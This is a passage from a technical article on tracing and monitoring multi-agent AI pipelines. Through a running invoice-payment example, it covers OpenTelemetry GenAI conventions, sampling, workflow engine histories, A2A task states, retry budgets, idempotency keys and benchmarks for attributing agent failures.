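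Two developers may record the same step under different names, which makes their traces hard to compare. OpenTelemetry's *semantic conventions* are agreed names for spans and for their *attributes*, the named values that a span contains. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents and workflows, and a companion page covers model calls and tools. GenAI is short for generative AI. The spans that matter most for a pipeline are these:

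| Span | What it records | Main attributes | Content that users must switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service | model provider, model, agent's ID, name, description and version | system instructions |
| `invoke_agent` | one call to an agent | those above, plus conversation ID, token counts and why the model stopped writing | messages, system instructions, tool definitions |
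| `invoke_workflow` | a process made up of several agents or model operations | workflow name | messages |
| `execute_tool` | one call to a tool | tool's name and type, ID of the call | arguments and result |

Tokens are the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. Any of these spans can also have an error type, such as "timeout".

The conventions always require the operation's name and the model provider for `invoke_agent`, but only the operation's name for `invoke_workflow`. For `invoke_agent`, they require the agent's name and ID only when these are available or applicable, so a trace can follow the conventions without naming any agent.

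The choice of framework also affects the trace. OpenTelemetry reserves `invoke_workflow` for software that can reliably distinguish a workflow from an agent. CrewAI, a framework that groups agents into "crews", should record `invoke_workflow`. Google's ADK treats a workflow as an agent that directs other agents, so it should record `invoke_agent` instead. If a company uses both frameworks and searches its traces only for `invoke_workflow`, it will miss its ADK workflows.

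Since the spring, OpenTelemetry has also added a span for planning. Krishnachaitanyakc (2026), in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, described a research agent that takes 1,200 milliseconds and gives a wrong answer. Its trace begins with a 400-millisecond model call, which could be planning, reasoning or a first attempt at the answer. An engineer would change the prompt if the plan was bad, but would need a better tool if the plan was good and the data was stale. A `plan` span around the first call shows how long the planning took and whether it failed. The proposal restricted the span to frameworks with an explicit planning step. By August, Wang listed `plan` among the current operations.

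### The invoice run as a tree

Under these conventions, the invoice run could produce the following trace. The tree leaves out the Intake agent's later note about a similar invoice.

```
Span                                    Start      Duration
invoke_workflow supplier_payment        13:39:50   22 min 20 s
├── invoke_agent Intake                 13:39:51   11 s
│   └── chat example-model              13:39:52   8 s
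├── invoke_agent Checker                13:40:01   1 min 19 s
│   ├── execute_tool get_order          13:40:03   2 s
│   └── chat example-model              13:40:06   1 min 12 s
├── invoke_agent Payer                  13:41:23   20 min 40 s
│   ├── chat example-model              13:41:23   2 s
│   ├── execute_tool request_approval   13:41:25   16 min 47 s
│   ├── chat example-model              13:58:12   2 s
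│   ├── execute_tool pay_invoice        13:58:15   30 s   error: timeout
│   └── execute_tool pay_invoice        14:02:00   2 s
└── invoke_agent Notifier               14:02:04   5 s
    ├── chat example-model              14:02:04   3 s
    └── execute_tool send_email         14:02:08   1 s
```

There is no `create_agent` span because the four agents existed before the invoice arrived. A `chat` span records a model call.

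The tree shows that most of the time went on waiting for approval. It also shows the clock error from the log, since the Checker appears to start a second before the Intake agent finishes. The four agents are siblings under the workflow, so the tree does not show that the Payer depended on the Checker's result. A link would have to record that dependency.

At 13:50, however, an operator would have seen much less. OpenTelemetry's software normally sends a span only when the span ends, and the spans for the approval request, the Payer and the whole run were all still open. The store held only the spans for the finished work of the Intake agent and the Checker, and for one short model call by the Payer. Those spans would have been the same if the Payer had crashed at 13:41:26, so an operator checking a run in progress needs the workflow engine's event history.

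### Questions the standard fields leave open

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* listed 50 current attributes when OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Twelve of them describe the settings of a request to a model, such as temperature or maximum length, and don't contain answers to any of the questions below.

| Operator's question | What the standard fields offer instead |
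|---|---|
| Why did the run take this branch? | the next span, which shows the branch but not the reason |
| Which attempt is this? | repeated spans with the same tool name |
| Is this step blocked, and by what? | a long duration, once the span has ended |
| Who approved the action? | the result of the approval tool, if the company stores results |
| What authority did the agent have? | the agent's ID, name and version |

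In his August account of the new repository, Wang mentions additions such as planning and memory operations but no field for any of these five.

The *finish reason* in the conventions records only why the model stopped writing, such as reaching the length limit, so it cannot be used to answer the question about branches. The finish reason would be "stop" whether or not the Checker decided that "site works, phase 2" matches the purchase order.

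Attempts are hard to count from the tree alone. Its two `pay_invoice` spans could be one payment with a retry or two separate payments. The idempotency key would distinguish these cases, but it is one of the tool's arguments, which the trace does not include by default. For model calls, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) explains that a single span should cover the call and its automatic retries. This makes the duration accurate but hides the number of attempts. OpenTelemetry's general conventions for web requests include a field for the number of times software has resent a request. This field could help if the Payer reaches the bank over the web and the same library handles the resending. But if the agent itself decides to call the tool again, that starts a new request and the count restarts.

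The conventions have no operation for approval either, so the tree records the request to the finance officer as an ordinary tool call. Developers could name the tool `ask_finance` or `human_check`, so a program searching for approvals across several pipelines would have to know all the names.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* argues that the conventions suit a developer better than an auditor. The agent's ID, name and version identify the software that ran, which a developer needs to trace a fault to a particular build. An auditor wants to know who authorised the agent to act, under what constraints, and whether those constraints held. In the invoice run, the trace can show that version 1.4 of the Payer sent the money, but no standard field records that the company allows it to pay only approved invoices above €10,000. Krishnachaitanyakc's proposal left delegation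 for a later change.

Traces also don't record why an action did not happen. A missing payment span could mean that the officer refused the invoice, that the Payer crashed, or that nobody asked the officer. *Proposal*, posted by slovingu8688-beep on OpenTelemetry's issue tracker, suggests a standard event for a decision that a system evaluated and deliberately did not carry out, and cites the traceability requirements of the EU's AI Act as one reason. The event would attach to existing spans and not enforce anything. In January 2026, the proposal was still waiting for a first review.

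Companies can add their own attributes for all of this. The Payer's developers could attach the attempt number, the approval's identifier and the reason code for a branch to the spans in the tree. Other companies' tools would store these values but would not be able to interpret them.

### Status in late 2026

The conventions changed several times during the year. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.41 added `invoke_workflow`, split `invoke_agent` into separate forms for remote and in-process agents, and included the tool's name in `execute_tool` span names. In May, OpenTelemetry still labelled the conventions "Development", meaning names and structures may change, and had published no date for making them stable.

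In June, the project moved them out of its main collection so that they could develop at their own pace. On 7 June, the new repository's front page listed no releases and had "TODO" in place of the schema address, which telemetry can include to show which version of the names it uses. There was still no official release on 21 August, according to Wang, and on 4 December Holloran wrote that everything in the repository was still labelled "Development".

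One attribute seems to have been renamed in this short period. OpenTelemetry's list at the time of the move includes `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`, for input that the provider stores for reuse. Holloran's code from December uses `cache_write` in place of `cache_creation`. A dashboard that queries the old name would show nothing for new data, and the user might conclude that the agents had stopped using the cache. Holloran advises developers to keep their tracing software at a fixed version and not to build dashboards that they cannot rename.

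Under OpenTelemetry's transition rule, tracing software that used version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old names by default and offer the latest ones as an option. Two programs can therefore both follow the rule and record the same step differently.

Companies have started using the standard before a stable version is available. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reported that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its Claude Platform as a public beta in October. Developers can send traces from Anthropic's programming interface, hosted agents and software development kits to the monitoring tools they already use.

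Adding tracing to each new framework takes engineers a lot of time, and OpenTelemetry has begun to test whether AI agents can do much of the work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a team of agents that inspects a framework, proposes a plan, writes the code and checks the resulting telemetry against the conventions with a tool called Weaver. Engineers review the plan and the code. This could help the conventions spread faster, but Weaver can only check for fields that the conventions define, so it would pass a trace that doesn't record an approver.

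### What sampling leaves out

Storing every span of every run can be expensive, so many companies keep only a sample. In *head sampling*, the software decides whether to record a run when it starts, before anyone knows whether it will fail. The flag at the end of the `traceparent` line passes the decision on to the other programs. OpenTelemetry recommends that software supply an agent's operation name, provider, model and server address when it opens the span, because a sampler may need them to make the decision.

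Suppose the accounts department handles 200 invoices a day and keeps a random 1% of its traces. It will keep two traces a day on average, and none on about 13% of days. If the Payer pays one invoice twice, the department has a 99% chance of having no trace of that run. It can use the sample to estimate how long the Checker usually takes, but not to show that every payment had an approval.

In *tail sampling*, a program collects all the spans of a run before deciding whether to keep them, so it can select runs with errors or long delays. It has to hold the spans until the run ends, which becomes difficult when an officer takes days to decide. A rule that kept only runs with reported errors would also discard silent failures, which made up most of the failures that Ma and colleagues recorded.

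A company can avoid part of the problem by sampling according to risk. It could keep every trace of an invoice above €10,000 and a small share of the rest, if the software adds the amount to the first span as its own attribute. An engineer may still change the sampling rule to save money, so the evidence of an approval should not depend on it. This is one reason to keep a separate approval record.

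### What happens to message contents

By default, a trace under these conventions contains no messages, system instructions or tool arguments. The default setting is `NO_CONTENT`, and Holloran lists three other values, which record the content on spans, in separate events or in both. The event for model calls can store the chat history independently of the main trace, although Wang notes that not every programming language supports this event yet.

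Privacy is one reason for the default. An older version of the conventions, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, warns that people may enter personal information they do not want sent to a monitoring system. Holloran adds that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. In the invoice run, the messages contain the supplier's bank details, and everyone with access to the dashboard could read them.

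Size is the other reason to keep full content out of traces. Prompts can exceed many tracing systems' attribute size limits, and a long conversation may be sent to the model again at every step, so a trace with full content can store the same text many times. For production systems, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it on the span. The company can then give the finance department access to the payment data without giving every engineer access.

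Without the content, the trace of the invoice run shows that the Payer called `pay_invoice` twice but not how much it sent, to which account or under which approval. If the Payer had mistyped a digit of the account number on the second attempt, the trace would look the same. An investigator also can't see what the Checker read before it accepted the invoice. Later experiments measure how much such missing inputs hamper diagnosis.

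The company could add three short attributes to each payment span: the action's digest (7c1e), the approval's identifier (A-31) and the idempotency key (K-88). A program could then check that both attempts belonged to the same approved action, and the trace wouldn't need to include the account number. These would be the company's own fields, and Wang recommends using such fields alongside the standard ones rather than instead of them.

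### From the specification to a real system

The conventions describe what software should record, so a company that buys a product with "OpenTelemetry support" still has to check what the product actually records. Wang, whose employer sells a gateway that sits between companies and their model providers, points out that a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. If the invoice pipeline relied on a gateway for its trace and the Payer called the bank directly, the trace would include the model calls but not the payments.

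A correctly named field can also hold the wrong value. Under the conventions, the count of input tokens should include those the provider read from its cache. Holloran explains that OpenAI's count includes them, while Anthropic's leaves them out and reports them separately. For a request with 10,000 input tokens, 9,000 of them from the cache, a program that copied the provider's number would record 10,000 for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic, which would make the chart of costs wrong.

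The most direct check is to run a few test invoices and read the raw spans. In one test, an engineer can cut the connection to the bank after the first payment attempt and see whether the trace shows two attempts with the same key. In another, the finance officer can refuse the payment, and the engineer can see whether the trace records the refusal differently from a crash.

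## How workflow engines record state, retries and blocked steps

A workflow engine adds an entry to its history when it schedules a step and another when the step ends, so the history covers work that is still in progress. At 13:50, when the trace store held only finished spans, the history of the invoice run would have contained roughly this:

| Step | Scheduled | Completed | Saved result |
|---|---|---|---|
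| Intake's model call | 13:39:52 | 13:40:00 | supplier, amount, account number |
| Checker's order lookup | 13:40:03 | 13:40:05 | purchase order |
| Checker's model call | 13:40:06 | 13:41:18 | "match" |
| Payer's model call | 13:41:23 | 13:41:25 | "request approval" |
| Approval request | 13:41:25 | | |

The last row has no completion time, so an operator can see that the run is waiting for the result of the approval request.

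### Durable execution

Engines keep such histories mainly so that a run can survive a crash, which engineers call *durable execution*. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains how one open-source engine does it. Developers write the procedure as ordinary code and put everything that touches the outside world, such as a model call or a payment, into separate steps called *activities*. Programs called *workers* run the code and the activities, and a central service stores the history. Recovery from a crash has four stages:

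1. When the code reaches an activity, the worker sends the service a command. The service records that it has scheduled the activity, and later that the activity has started and completed, along with the result.
2. A worker dies while running the code between two activities. After 10 seconds without a response (the default), the service records a timeout and schedules the work again.
3. A worker fetches the history and runs the code from the beginning with the original input. Whenever it reaches an activity that the history lists as completed, it uses the stored result and does not run the activity again.
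4. Once the worker has passed the last recorded activity, it starts sending new commands.

Suppose the machine running the invoice pipeline crashes at 13:50 and the officer approves the payment at 13:58. Another worker runs the code from the top, but it reads the account number, the purchase order and the Checker's "match" from the history, so no agent calls its model again for the finished steps. It then goes on to the payment. A new model call might have returned "no match" for an invoice the officer had just approved. The history also preserves the output that the run acted on.

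Replay works only if the code sends the same commands in the same order each time. Temporal gives the example of a reporting program that draws a random number. In the original run the number is 84, so the program starts a four-hour timer. During replay the number is 14, so the program skips the timer and asks for the report. This command does not match the history, so the replay cannot continue. Model calls are just as unpredictable, so they belong in activities, where the service saves their output. The code that reads "match" and chooses the branch can then stay predictable.

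By default, the engine treats a mismatch as a temporary fault and keeps retrying until somebody fixes the code. A developer could cause a mismatch by removing a step from the invoice pipeline while a run was waiting for the officer. The run would still count as running, possibly for days, without progressing.

Mistral AI's *Events* describes a workflow engine that keeps the same kind of append-only history as Temporal and reads back the results of completed activities during replay.

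### Event histories and checkpoints

Other systems save results or snapshots and continue from those. DBOS's *Observability & Reproducibility* describes an engine that saves the outcome of each step and lets engineers *fork* a run, which means restarting it from a completed step with the saved data. In its example, an agent fails because a model returned badly formatted output. An engineer corrects the prompt and reruns the failed step, which then succeeds.

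DBOS's claim that forking reproduces failures deterministically holds for the state before the chosen step and for a tool that fails because of an output already saved. But if the engineer reruns the model call, the model may give a different answer even with the old prompt, as in Huang and colleagues' unchanged restarts. The engineer therefore needs to fork the run several times with each prompt to tell whether the new one made the difference.

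AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* recommends Step Functions, Amazon's own workflow engine, which saves the state at every transition and can "redrive" a failed run without losing all its progress. AWS also advises checking each stage's saved output before the next stage uses it. In the invoice pipeline, this check could compare the account number with the supplier register before passing it to the Payer.

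LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves a checkpoint, or snapshot of the whole state, after each *super-step*. LangChain, the company behind it, describes a super-step as a round in which all the scheduled steps run, possibly in parallel. A run with two steps in sequence produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the input, and one after each step. If one of several parallel steps fails, LangGraph keeps the outputs of the others so they don't have to run again.

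| System | What it saves | How a run continues | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | every event, with activity results | replays the code against the history | reuses all recorded outputs |
| DBOS | the outcome of each step | forks from a completed step | reuses outputs before the fork, repeats later calls |
| Step Functions | the state at every transition | redrives the failed run | depends on which stages finished |
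| LangGraph | a snapshot after each super-step | resumes or replays from a snapshot | reuses outputs before the snapshot, repeats later calls |

The word "replay" can therefore mislead. In Temporal it restores a run without repeating finished activities. In LangGraph it means going back to an earlier checkpoint and running everything after it again, including model calls, requests to other services and pauses for a person. If an engineer replayed the invoice run from the checkpoint before the payment, the Payer would contact the bank again. (Tests described later examine whether old approvals still work after such a rollback.)

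A checkpoint makes it easy to see what information an agent had, because it contains the whole state at one moment. It is less useful for counting attempts. If the Payer tries the bank three times within one LangGraph step, the next checkpoint contains only the state after the last try, unless the developers saved the earlier tries. An event history has the same weakness when code retries inside a single activity. Temporal's history can contain only what the engine received, although Temporal calls it "a complete and durable log of everything that has happened".

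People can also edit a LangGraph run's state. The edit creates a new checkpoint and leaves the old one intact, but the person making it can choose which step to attribute it to. An investigator who finds a new account number under the Checker's name should find out whether the Checker produced it or an engineer entered it.

How much of a LangGraph run survives a crash depends on a setting. The "exit" mode saves nothing until the run finishes, fails or pauses for a person. The "async" mode saves checkpoints while the next step runs. Even with "sync", the strictest mode in the JavaScript version, a crash can lose recent checkpoints because steps can proceed before the writes finish. In every mode, a run that crashes before its first checkpoint looks the same as one that never started. LangChain advises developers who need to distinguish them to record the request in their own database before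 starting the run. For the invoice pipeline, that would mean adding one row for each invoice that arrives.

### Task states in the Agent2Agent protocol

A company cannot read the event history of an agent that belongs to somebody else. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is an open standard for delegating tasks to such agents. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide to the version that became final in March, explains that the client receives a description of the agent, a task ID and the states the task passes through, but no view of its tools, memory or plan. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines these nine states:

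| State | Definition | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| submitted | the agent has acknowledged the task | the request arrived, but work may not have begun |
| working | the agent is processing the task | the task isn't waiting for the client, but it may not be progressing |
| input required | the agent needs more input from the user | the next move is the client's |
| auth required | the agent needs authentication | a credential or a person's approval is missing |
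| completed | the task finished successfully | the agent reported success, which may be wrong |
| failed | the task finished with an error | the task is over, but some of its effects may remain |
| canceled | somebody cancelled the task before it finished | earlier actions may still have taken effect |
| rejected | the agent decided not to do the task | the refusal may have come at the start or later |
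| unspecified | the state is unknown | nothing |

Completed, failed, canceled and rejected are final states. A client gets an error if it sends a message to a task in any of them or tries to cancel it.

In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the "auth required" state can mean, for example, that an agent needs an access token or that it needs a person's approval before a destructive action. The agent must normally attach a message explaining what it needs. A dashboard should display this message alongside the state, because the state alone doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

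A client that is itself an agent can pass the request on by putting its own task into "auth required". A chain of three tasks may then be waiting for one person, and an operator has to follow it to find out who that is. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the protocol deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. The agent may also receive the permission through another channel and resume work before the client is notified. A change from "auth required" to "working" is therefore poor evidence that the right person approved the right action. The protocol also has no separate state for a person's refusal, since "rejected" refers to the agent's own decision.

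A2A does not require agents to keep a list of past states. A task contains its current status and whichever messages the agent kept, and a client that loses its connection can miss updates. A company that wants a history of transitions has to save each update as it arrives. Stuck tasks also take some effort to find. Clients can request all "working" tasks, but the list starts with the most recently updated and has at most 100 tasks per page, so those that have gone longest without an update come last.

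By default, a client's request stays open until the task ends or needs something from the client. Ghumare warns that this works for a five-second answer but causes timeouts on a twenty-minute job. The remote agent may still be working when the client times out, so resending the task may start it twice.

### Backoff and retry budgets

Software needs to identify the kind of error before retrying. AWS recommends retrying temporary errors, switching to a fallback for persistent ones, and sending a failure to a person only when neither helps. A fallback might be a stored answer or a different tool.

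Retries should also be spread out in time. The usual method is *exponential backoff with full jitter*, in which the longest possible wait doubles after every failure and the actual wait is random:

Wₖ = random(0, min(M, b × 2ᵏ⁻¹))

Here Wₖ is the wait before the k-th retry, b is the limit for the first wait, and M is the highest limit. With b = 1 second and M = 30 seconds, the limits for the first six retries are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 30 seconds. On average each wait is half its limit, so the waits before the first five retries total about 15.5 seconds. The Payer waited 3 minutes and 15 seconds after its timeout, so it could have been using b = 5 minutes.

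Jitter, the random element in the retry delay, prevents runs from retrying together. If a model provider goes down and 200 runs fail at once, backoff without jitter makes all 200 retry after one second, then again two seconds later. With jitter, retries under the 16-second limit arrive at about 12 or 13 per second.

Nested retries can undo this care. In the invoice pipeline, the library that contacts the model provider may retry a request, the agent may retry the model call, and the engine may retry the agent's whole step. If each of n layers makes up to r attempts, and C(n) is the greatest number of requests, then

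C(n) = r × C(n − 1), with C(0) = 1, so C(n) = rⁿ

because every attempt at the outer layer sets off a full set of attempts at the layers inside it.

| Attempts per layer | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 |

If three nested layers each make three attempts and every request fails, the step sends 27 requests. If each request takes 30 seconds to time out, the step lasts at least 13.5 minutes, and anyone watching may think it is stuck. A trace that records each model call and its automatic retries as one span would contain only nine spans for the 27 requests.

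The simplest remedy is to retry at one layer only. Another is a *retry budget*, a limit on the total number of retries. AWS recommends budgets but gives no numbers. A budget can apply to a run, such as five retries shared by all its layers, or to a service, such as one retry for every ten first attempts. Under the second rule, 1,000 first attempts to reach a failing provider would produce at most 1,100 requests in total, compared with 27,000 in the three-layer example. When a budget runs out, the engine should record that as the reason for stopping. Otherwise, an operator may blame the last error.

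The record of each attempt needs enough detail to show whether it repeated the same action. For the Payer's two attempts, it could look like this:

| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Layer that started it | workflow engine | workflow engine |
| Sent | 13:58:15 | 14:02:00 |
| Action and approval | 7c1e, A-31 | 7c1e, A-31 |
| Idempotency key | K-88 | K-88 |
| Changes since the last attempt | | none |
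| Outcome | no answer by 13:58:45 | bank confirms |
| Type of error | temporary, effect unknown | |
| Next attempt due | 14:02:00 | |
| Retries left | 2 | 1 |

The row for changes matters because agents do not always repeat a failed step exactly. AWS suggests they first try to recover by refining the prompt, rebuilding the context or choosing another tool. That is sensible for a web search, but for a payment, choosing another tool could mean sending the money through a second bank, which has no record of K-88.

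### When the bank's answer is lost

In one version of the invoice run, the Payer sends its instruction at 13:58:15 and the bank pays €12,400 a second later. The connection drops before the bank's answer arrives, and the request times out at 13:58:45. The history records the attempt but no result. It would look the same if the instruction had never reached the bank, or if the bank were still processing it.

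| What happened to the first attempt | No retry | Retry without a key | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank never received it | no payment | one payment | one payment |
| The bank paid, but its answer was lost | one payment | two payments | one payment |

Without a key, the bank receives two valid instructions and pays €24,800. With K-88, it finds that it has already handled this key and returns the original confirmation without paying again.

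This protection works only if the engine saves the key before the first attempt or computes it from something fixed, such as the run and step identifiers. If the payment step generated a new random key every time it ran, a retry after a crash would carry K-89 and the bank would pay again. The bank also has to store the key and the payment in one indivisible operation, and keep the key for longer than any retry could take. It should reject any request that reuses a key with a different amount or account.

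Durable execution can still repeat a step that has already run. If a worker crashes after the bank responds but before the service records the result, the history shows an unfinished activity and the engine schedules it again. The engine skips only the steps that the saved history lists as completed.

The bank's log shows how many times the supplier was paid. If it has a single debit of €12,400, at 13:58:16 and with key K-88, the supplier received one payment, even though the trace contains two calls. The log also shows that the money left almost four minutes before the engine first recorded success at 14:02. If the officer had revoked the approval at 14:01:50, it would have been too late to stop the payment, and only the bank's log would show that.

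If a bank doesn't accept idempotency keys, the Payer should search the bank's log before it retries. A matching entry proves that the payment went through, but a missing entry doesn't prove that it failed, since the first instruction may still be on its way. If the bank can't rule that out, the run should go to a person.

The A2A specification for communication between agents lets an agent use the message ID to recognise a repeated request, but does not require it to do so. Datalite's *A2A Agent Task*, documentation for a process engine, asks for a test before an agent goes into service to confirm that sending the identical message twice does not create duplicate work. A2A notifications can also arrive more than once, so a program that counts them could report one completed task as two.

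### Finding blocked steps

Four measurements help to find steps that have stopped.

A *heartbeat* is a regular message from a worker to show that it is still running. If workers send one every 10 seconds and the engine raises an alarm after three are missed, an operator learns of a crash within about 30 seconds. But a worker can keep sending heartbeats while its agent repeats the same steps without getting anywhere, so it helps to include a measure of progress in each message, such as the number of invoice lines checked.

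A *deadline* is the longest time a step may take. Temporal's examples allow five seconds for calculating a delivery distance and 45 minutes for importing sales data. A person's decision may need a day or more. If an approval deadline passes, the run should stop or go to another authorised person, and should never continue as though somebody had approved it.

*Age in the current state* is the time since the last transition. At 13:50, the invoice had been waiting for approval for 8 minutes and 35 seconds. Whether that is long depends on how quickly officers usually answer, so an alarm could go off when a run has waited longer than 95% of earlier runs. In A2A, an observer can calculate the age from the status's optional timestamp, but an agent may reset that timestamp by sending a progress message without changing state.

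*Queue length* is the number of items waiting for the same worker or person. If 12 invoices are waiting for an officer who decides four an hour, the newest will wait about three hours. If six arrive each hour, the queue grows by two an hour because there are too few officers, not because any single run is faulty.

A long wait alone does not reveal its cause. To find it, an operator needs records from both sides of the wait.

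| Cause | What the records contain | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow model | a model call with a start, no result and continuing heartbeats | other runs' calls to the same model are slow too, or parts of the answer are still arriving |
| Lost message | a sent message with no matching receipt | the receiver is running and its queue is empty |
| Deadlock | a cycle in the wait-for graph | the cycle is still there in a later consistent snapshot |
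| Unanswered approval | a request that reached the approval system, with no decision | the request is in an authorised officer's list |

In the log of the invoice run, event 5 is the Payer's request for approval and event 6 is its arrival in the approval system. At 13:50 the log contained both, so the officer had yet to decide. If event 6 had been missing, the officer would have had no request to decide on. If the log had contained the officer's approval but no receipt by the Payer, the answer would have been lost on the way back. The Payer's records would have been identical in all three cases. Reminding the officer helps only in the first case. In the other two, somebody has to resend a message.

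### When no records arrive

Alarms based on events can fail when the software that delivers those events fails. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) notes that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. In its example workflow, every service stays available while one transfer silently drops events. The error rate remains low, and the operator works from incomplete data.

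Records are also most likely to be lost during incidents, when people need them. The blog post *OpenTelemetry Collector* explains that the program that gathers telemetry holds some of it in memory and starts dropping data when memory runs short, which tends to happen under the heavy load of an incident.

A company can calculate how unlikely a gap in events is. If 200 invoices arrive over an eight-hour day, about six should arrive every 15 minutes. If they arrive independently, the chance of receiving none in a given 15 minutes is about 0.2%, so an alarm after a gap that long would be reasonable. Suppliers often send invoices in batches, however, so the company should check the threshold against its own records. The monitoring company Honeycomb tells its users to note when a service's events stopped and whether they have resumed, and to rule out an expected cause before handing the problem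 to another team.

Matching counts from different systems are better evidence that nothing was lost than a dashboard showing no errors. If the mail server received 200 invoices and the engine started 198 runs, two are missing, even if no program reported an error. The company can also send a test invoice through the pipeline every ten minutes. As long as the test's records arrive, recording works at least on that route, so a missing payment record for a real invoice is some evidence that the payment didn't happen.

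### Recording in the agent's code or beneath it

Vendors disagree about where a company should collect its records. Many monitoring products require developers to add a library to the agent's code. The alternative is to record in the *runtime*, the software that runs the agent and passes its calls to models and tools.

In *Observability for Non-Deterministic Agent Workflows*, Janakiram argues for recording agent workflows through the runtime rather than through libraries. He was writing for Diagrid, which sells a runtime called Catalyst. He says that libraries take continuing work to install and maintain, and that their coverage varies between frameworks, whereas a runtime covers several frameworks with one setting. Every runtime record identifies the application that acted and describes the same execution that the engine would use to recover from a crash. In his example, a refund agent starts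 failing overnight. The failed runs all stop at the step that drafts the refund, and the step's details contain an error from the model provider, which had received too many requests. The engineers find this without adding any code.

OpenTelemetry's conventions have fields for an agent's name and ID, which developers can fill in, although Janakiram writes that traces from libraries usually don't name the application that acted. Knowing which application acted also isn't enough to establish whose authority it had. Janakiram explains that Catalyst sends the history along a separate path from the engine's recovery data, although he also presents the two as one. A buyer should ask whether events can go missing on that path. Like a gateway, the runtime records only the calls that pass through it.

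Recording events from the agent's code can capture information the runtime may not have. The runtime can record a call to `pay_invoice`, but only the code can add that approval A-31 covers the action or that the run took this branch because the amount exceeded €10,000. AWS warns that without agent-specific notes, operators cannot search traces for the agent, type of task or model that failed. Janakiram concedes that libraries are better for judging the quality of an agent's reasoning, and expects most companies to use both.

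The supporters of recording in code also have products to sell. LangChain's page on checkpoints recommends LangSmith, its own monitoring service, which Janakiram lists among the competitors. AWS's guidance names Amazon products for running the workflow, collecting traces and enforcing the retry budget. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts OpenTelemetry, sells neither kind of product. Its *Telemetry that matters* (2026) treats the choice as a trade-off and recommends automatic collection for a fast start and for outside software whose code a company can't change.

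Companies can now also monitor an agent and its runtime from the operating system. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool that observes running Linux programs through eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system. The tool requires no changes to the source code, so it could reveal a connection to the bank that the Payer's developers had forgotten to trace. It would not show whether the finance officer had approved the payment.

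None of these publications measures which approach misses fewer failures, so the choice has to depend on what each can record. For the invoice pipeline, the runtime should record the order of steps, the attempts and the waiting times, so that these records do not depend on every developer remembering to add them. The Payer's code should add the identifiers that link each payment to its approval.

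## Experiments on locating and provoking failures

Even when the record of a failed run is complete, someone has to work out which step caused the failure. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well people and language models do this. Other researchers deliberately introduce a known fault and look for its effects in the records.

MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, was an early attempt to classify the failures of multi-agent systems. It divides them into poor specification, misalignment between agents, and problems with checking the result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) says MAST identifies 14 failure modes from more than 1,600 traces, and adds that poor coordination and faulty system design do as much harm as individual models' errors. In the invoice pipeline, the instructions might not define what counts as a match, the Checker might misread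 what the Intake agent sent, or nobody might compare the account number with the supplier register. A developer also needs to know where a failure happened, which these labels don't show.

### The first benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. In 126 logs, a program had assembled a team of agents for the task. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The tasks were questions from two public test sets, GAIA and AssistantBench.

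Three experts labelled each log with its *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first step that it judged to be a mistake. In the third, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the error until one step was left. These are the average accuracies over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task:

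| Method | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The 53.5% and 14.2% that the paper's summary attributes to "the best method" come from two different methods. Reading the whole log at once helped the model judge which agent was at fault, but with this method the model found the exact step less often than a random guess would. All three methods scored close to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

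The results were more useful in aggregate. In the Magentic-One logs, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often caused failures. A developer could use such counts to decide which agent to improve first, even if many of the individual attributions were wrong.

### What full traces add

The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Suppose the Checker accepts an invoice with the wrong amount. If the log contains only its answer, "match", an investigator can't tell whether the Checker misjudged the right amount or received the wrong one from the Intake agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

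In April 2026 they published TraceElephant, a benchmark with full traces. They ran three systems 380 times on public tasks and kept the 220 runs that failed:

| System | Design | Runs | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | a program assembles a team for each task | 147 | 85 |
| Magentic-One | an orchestrator directs a fixed team | 149 | 91 |
| SWE-Agent | one agent with separate planning and tool-use components | 84 | 44 |

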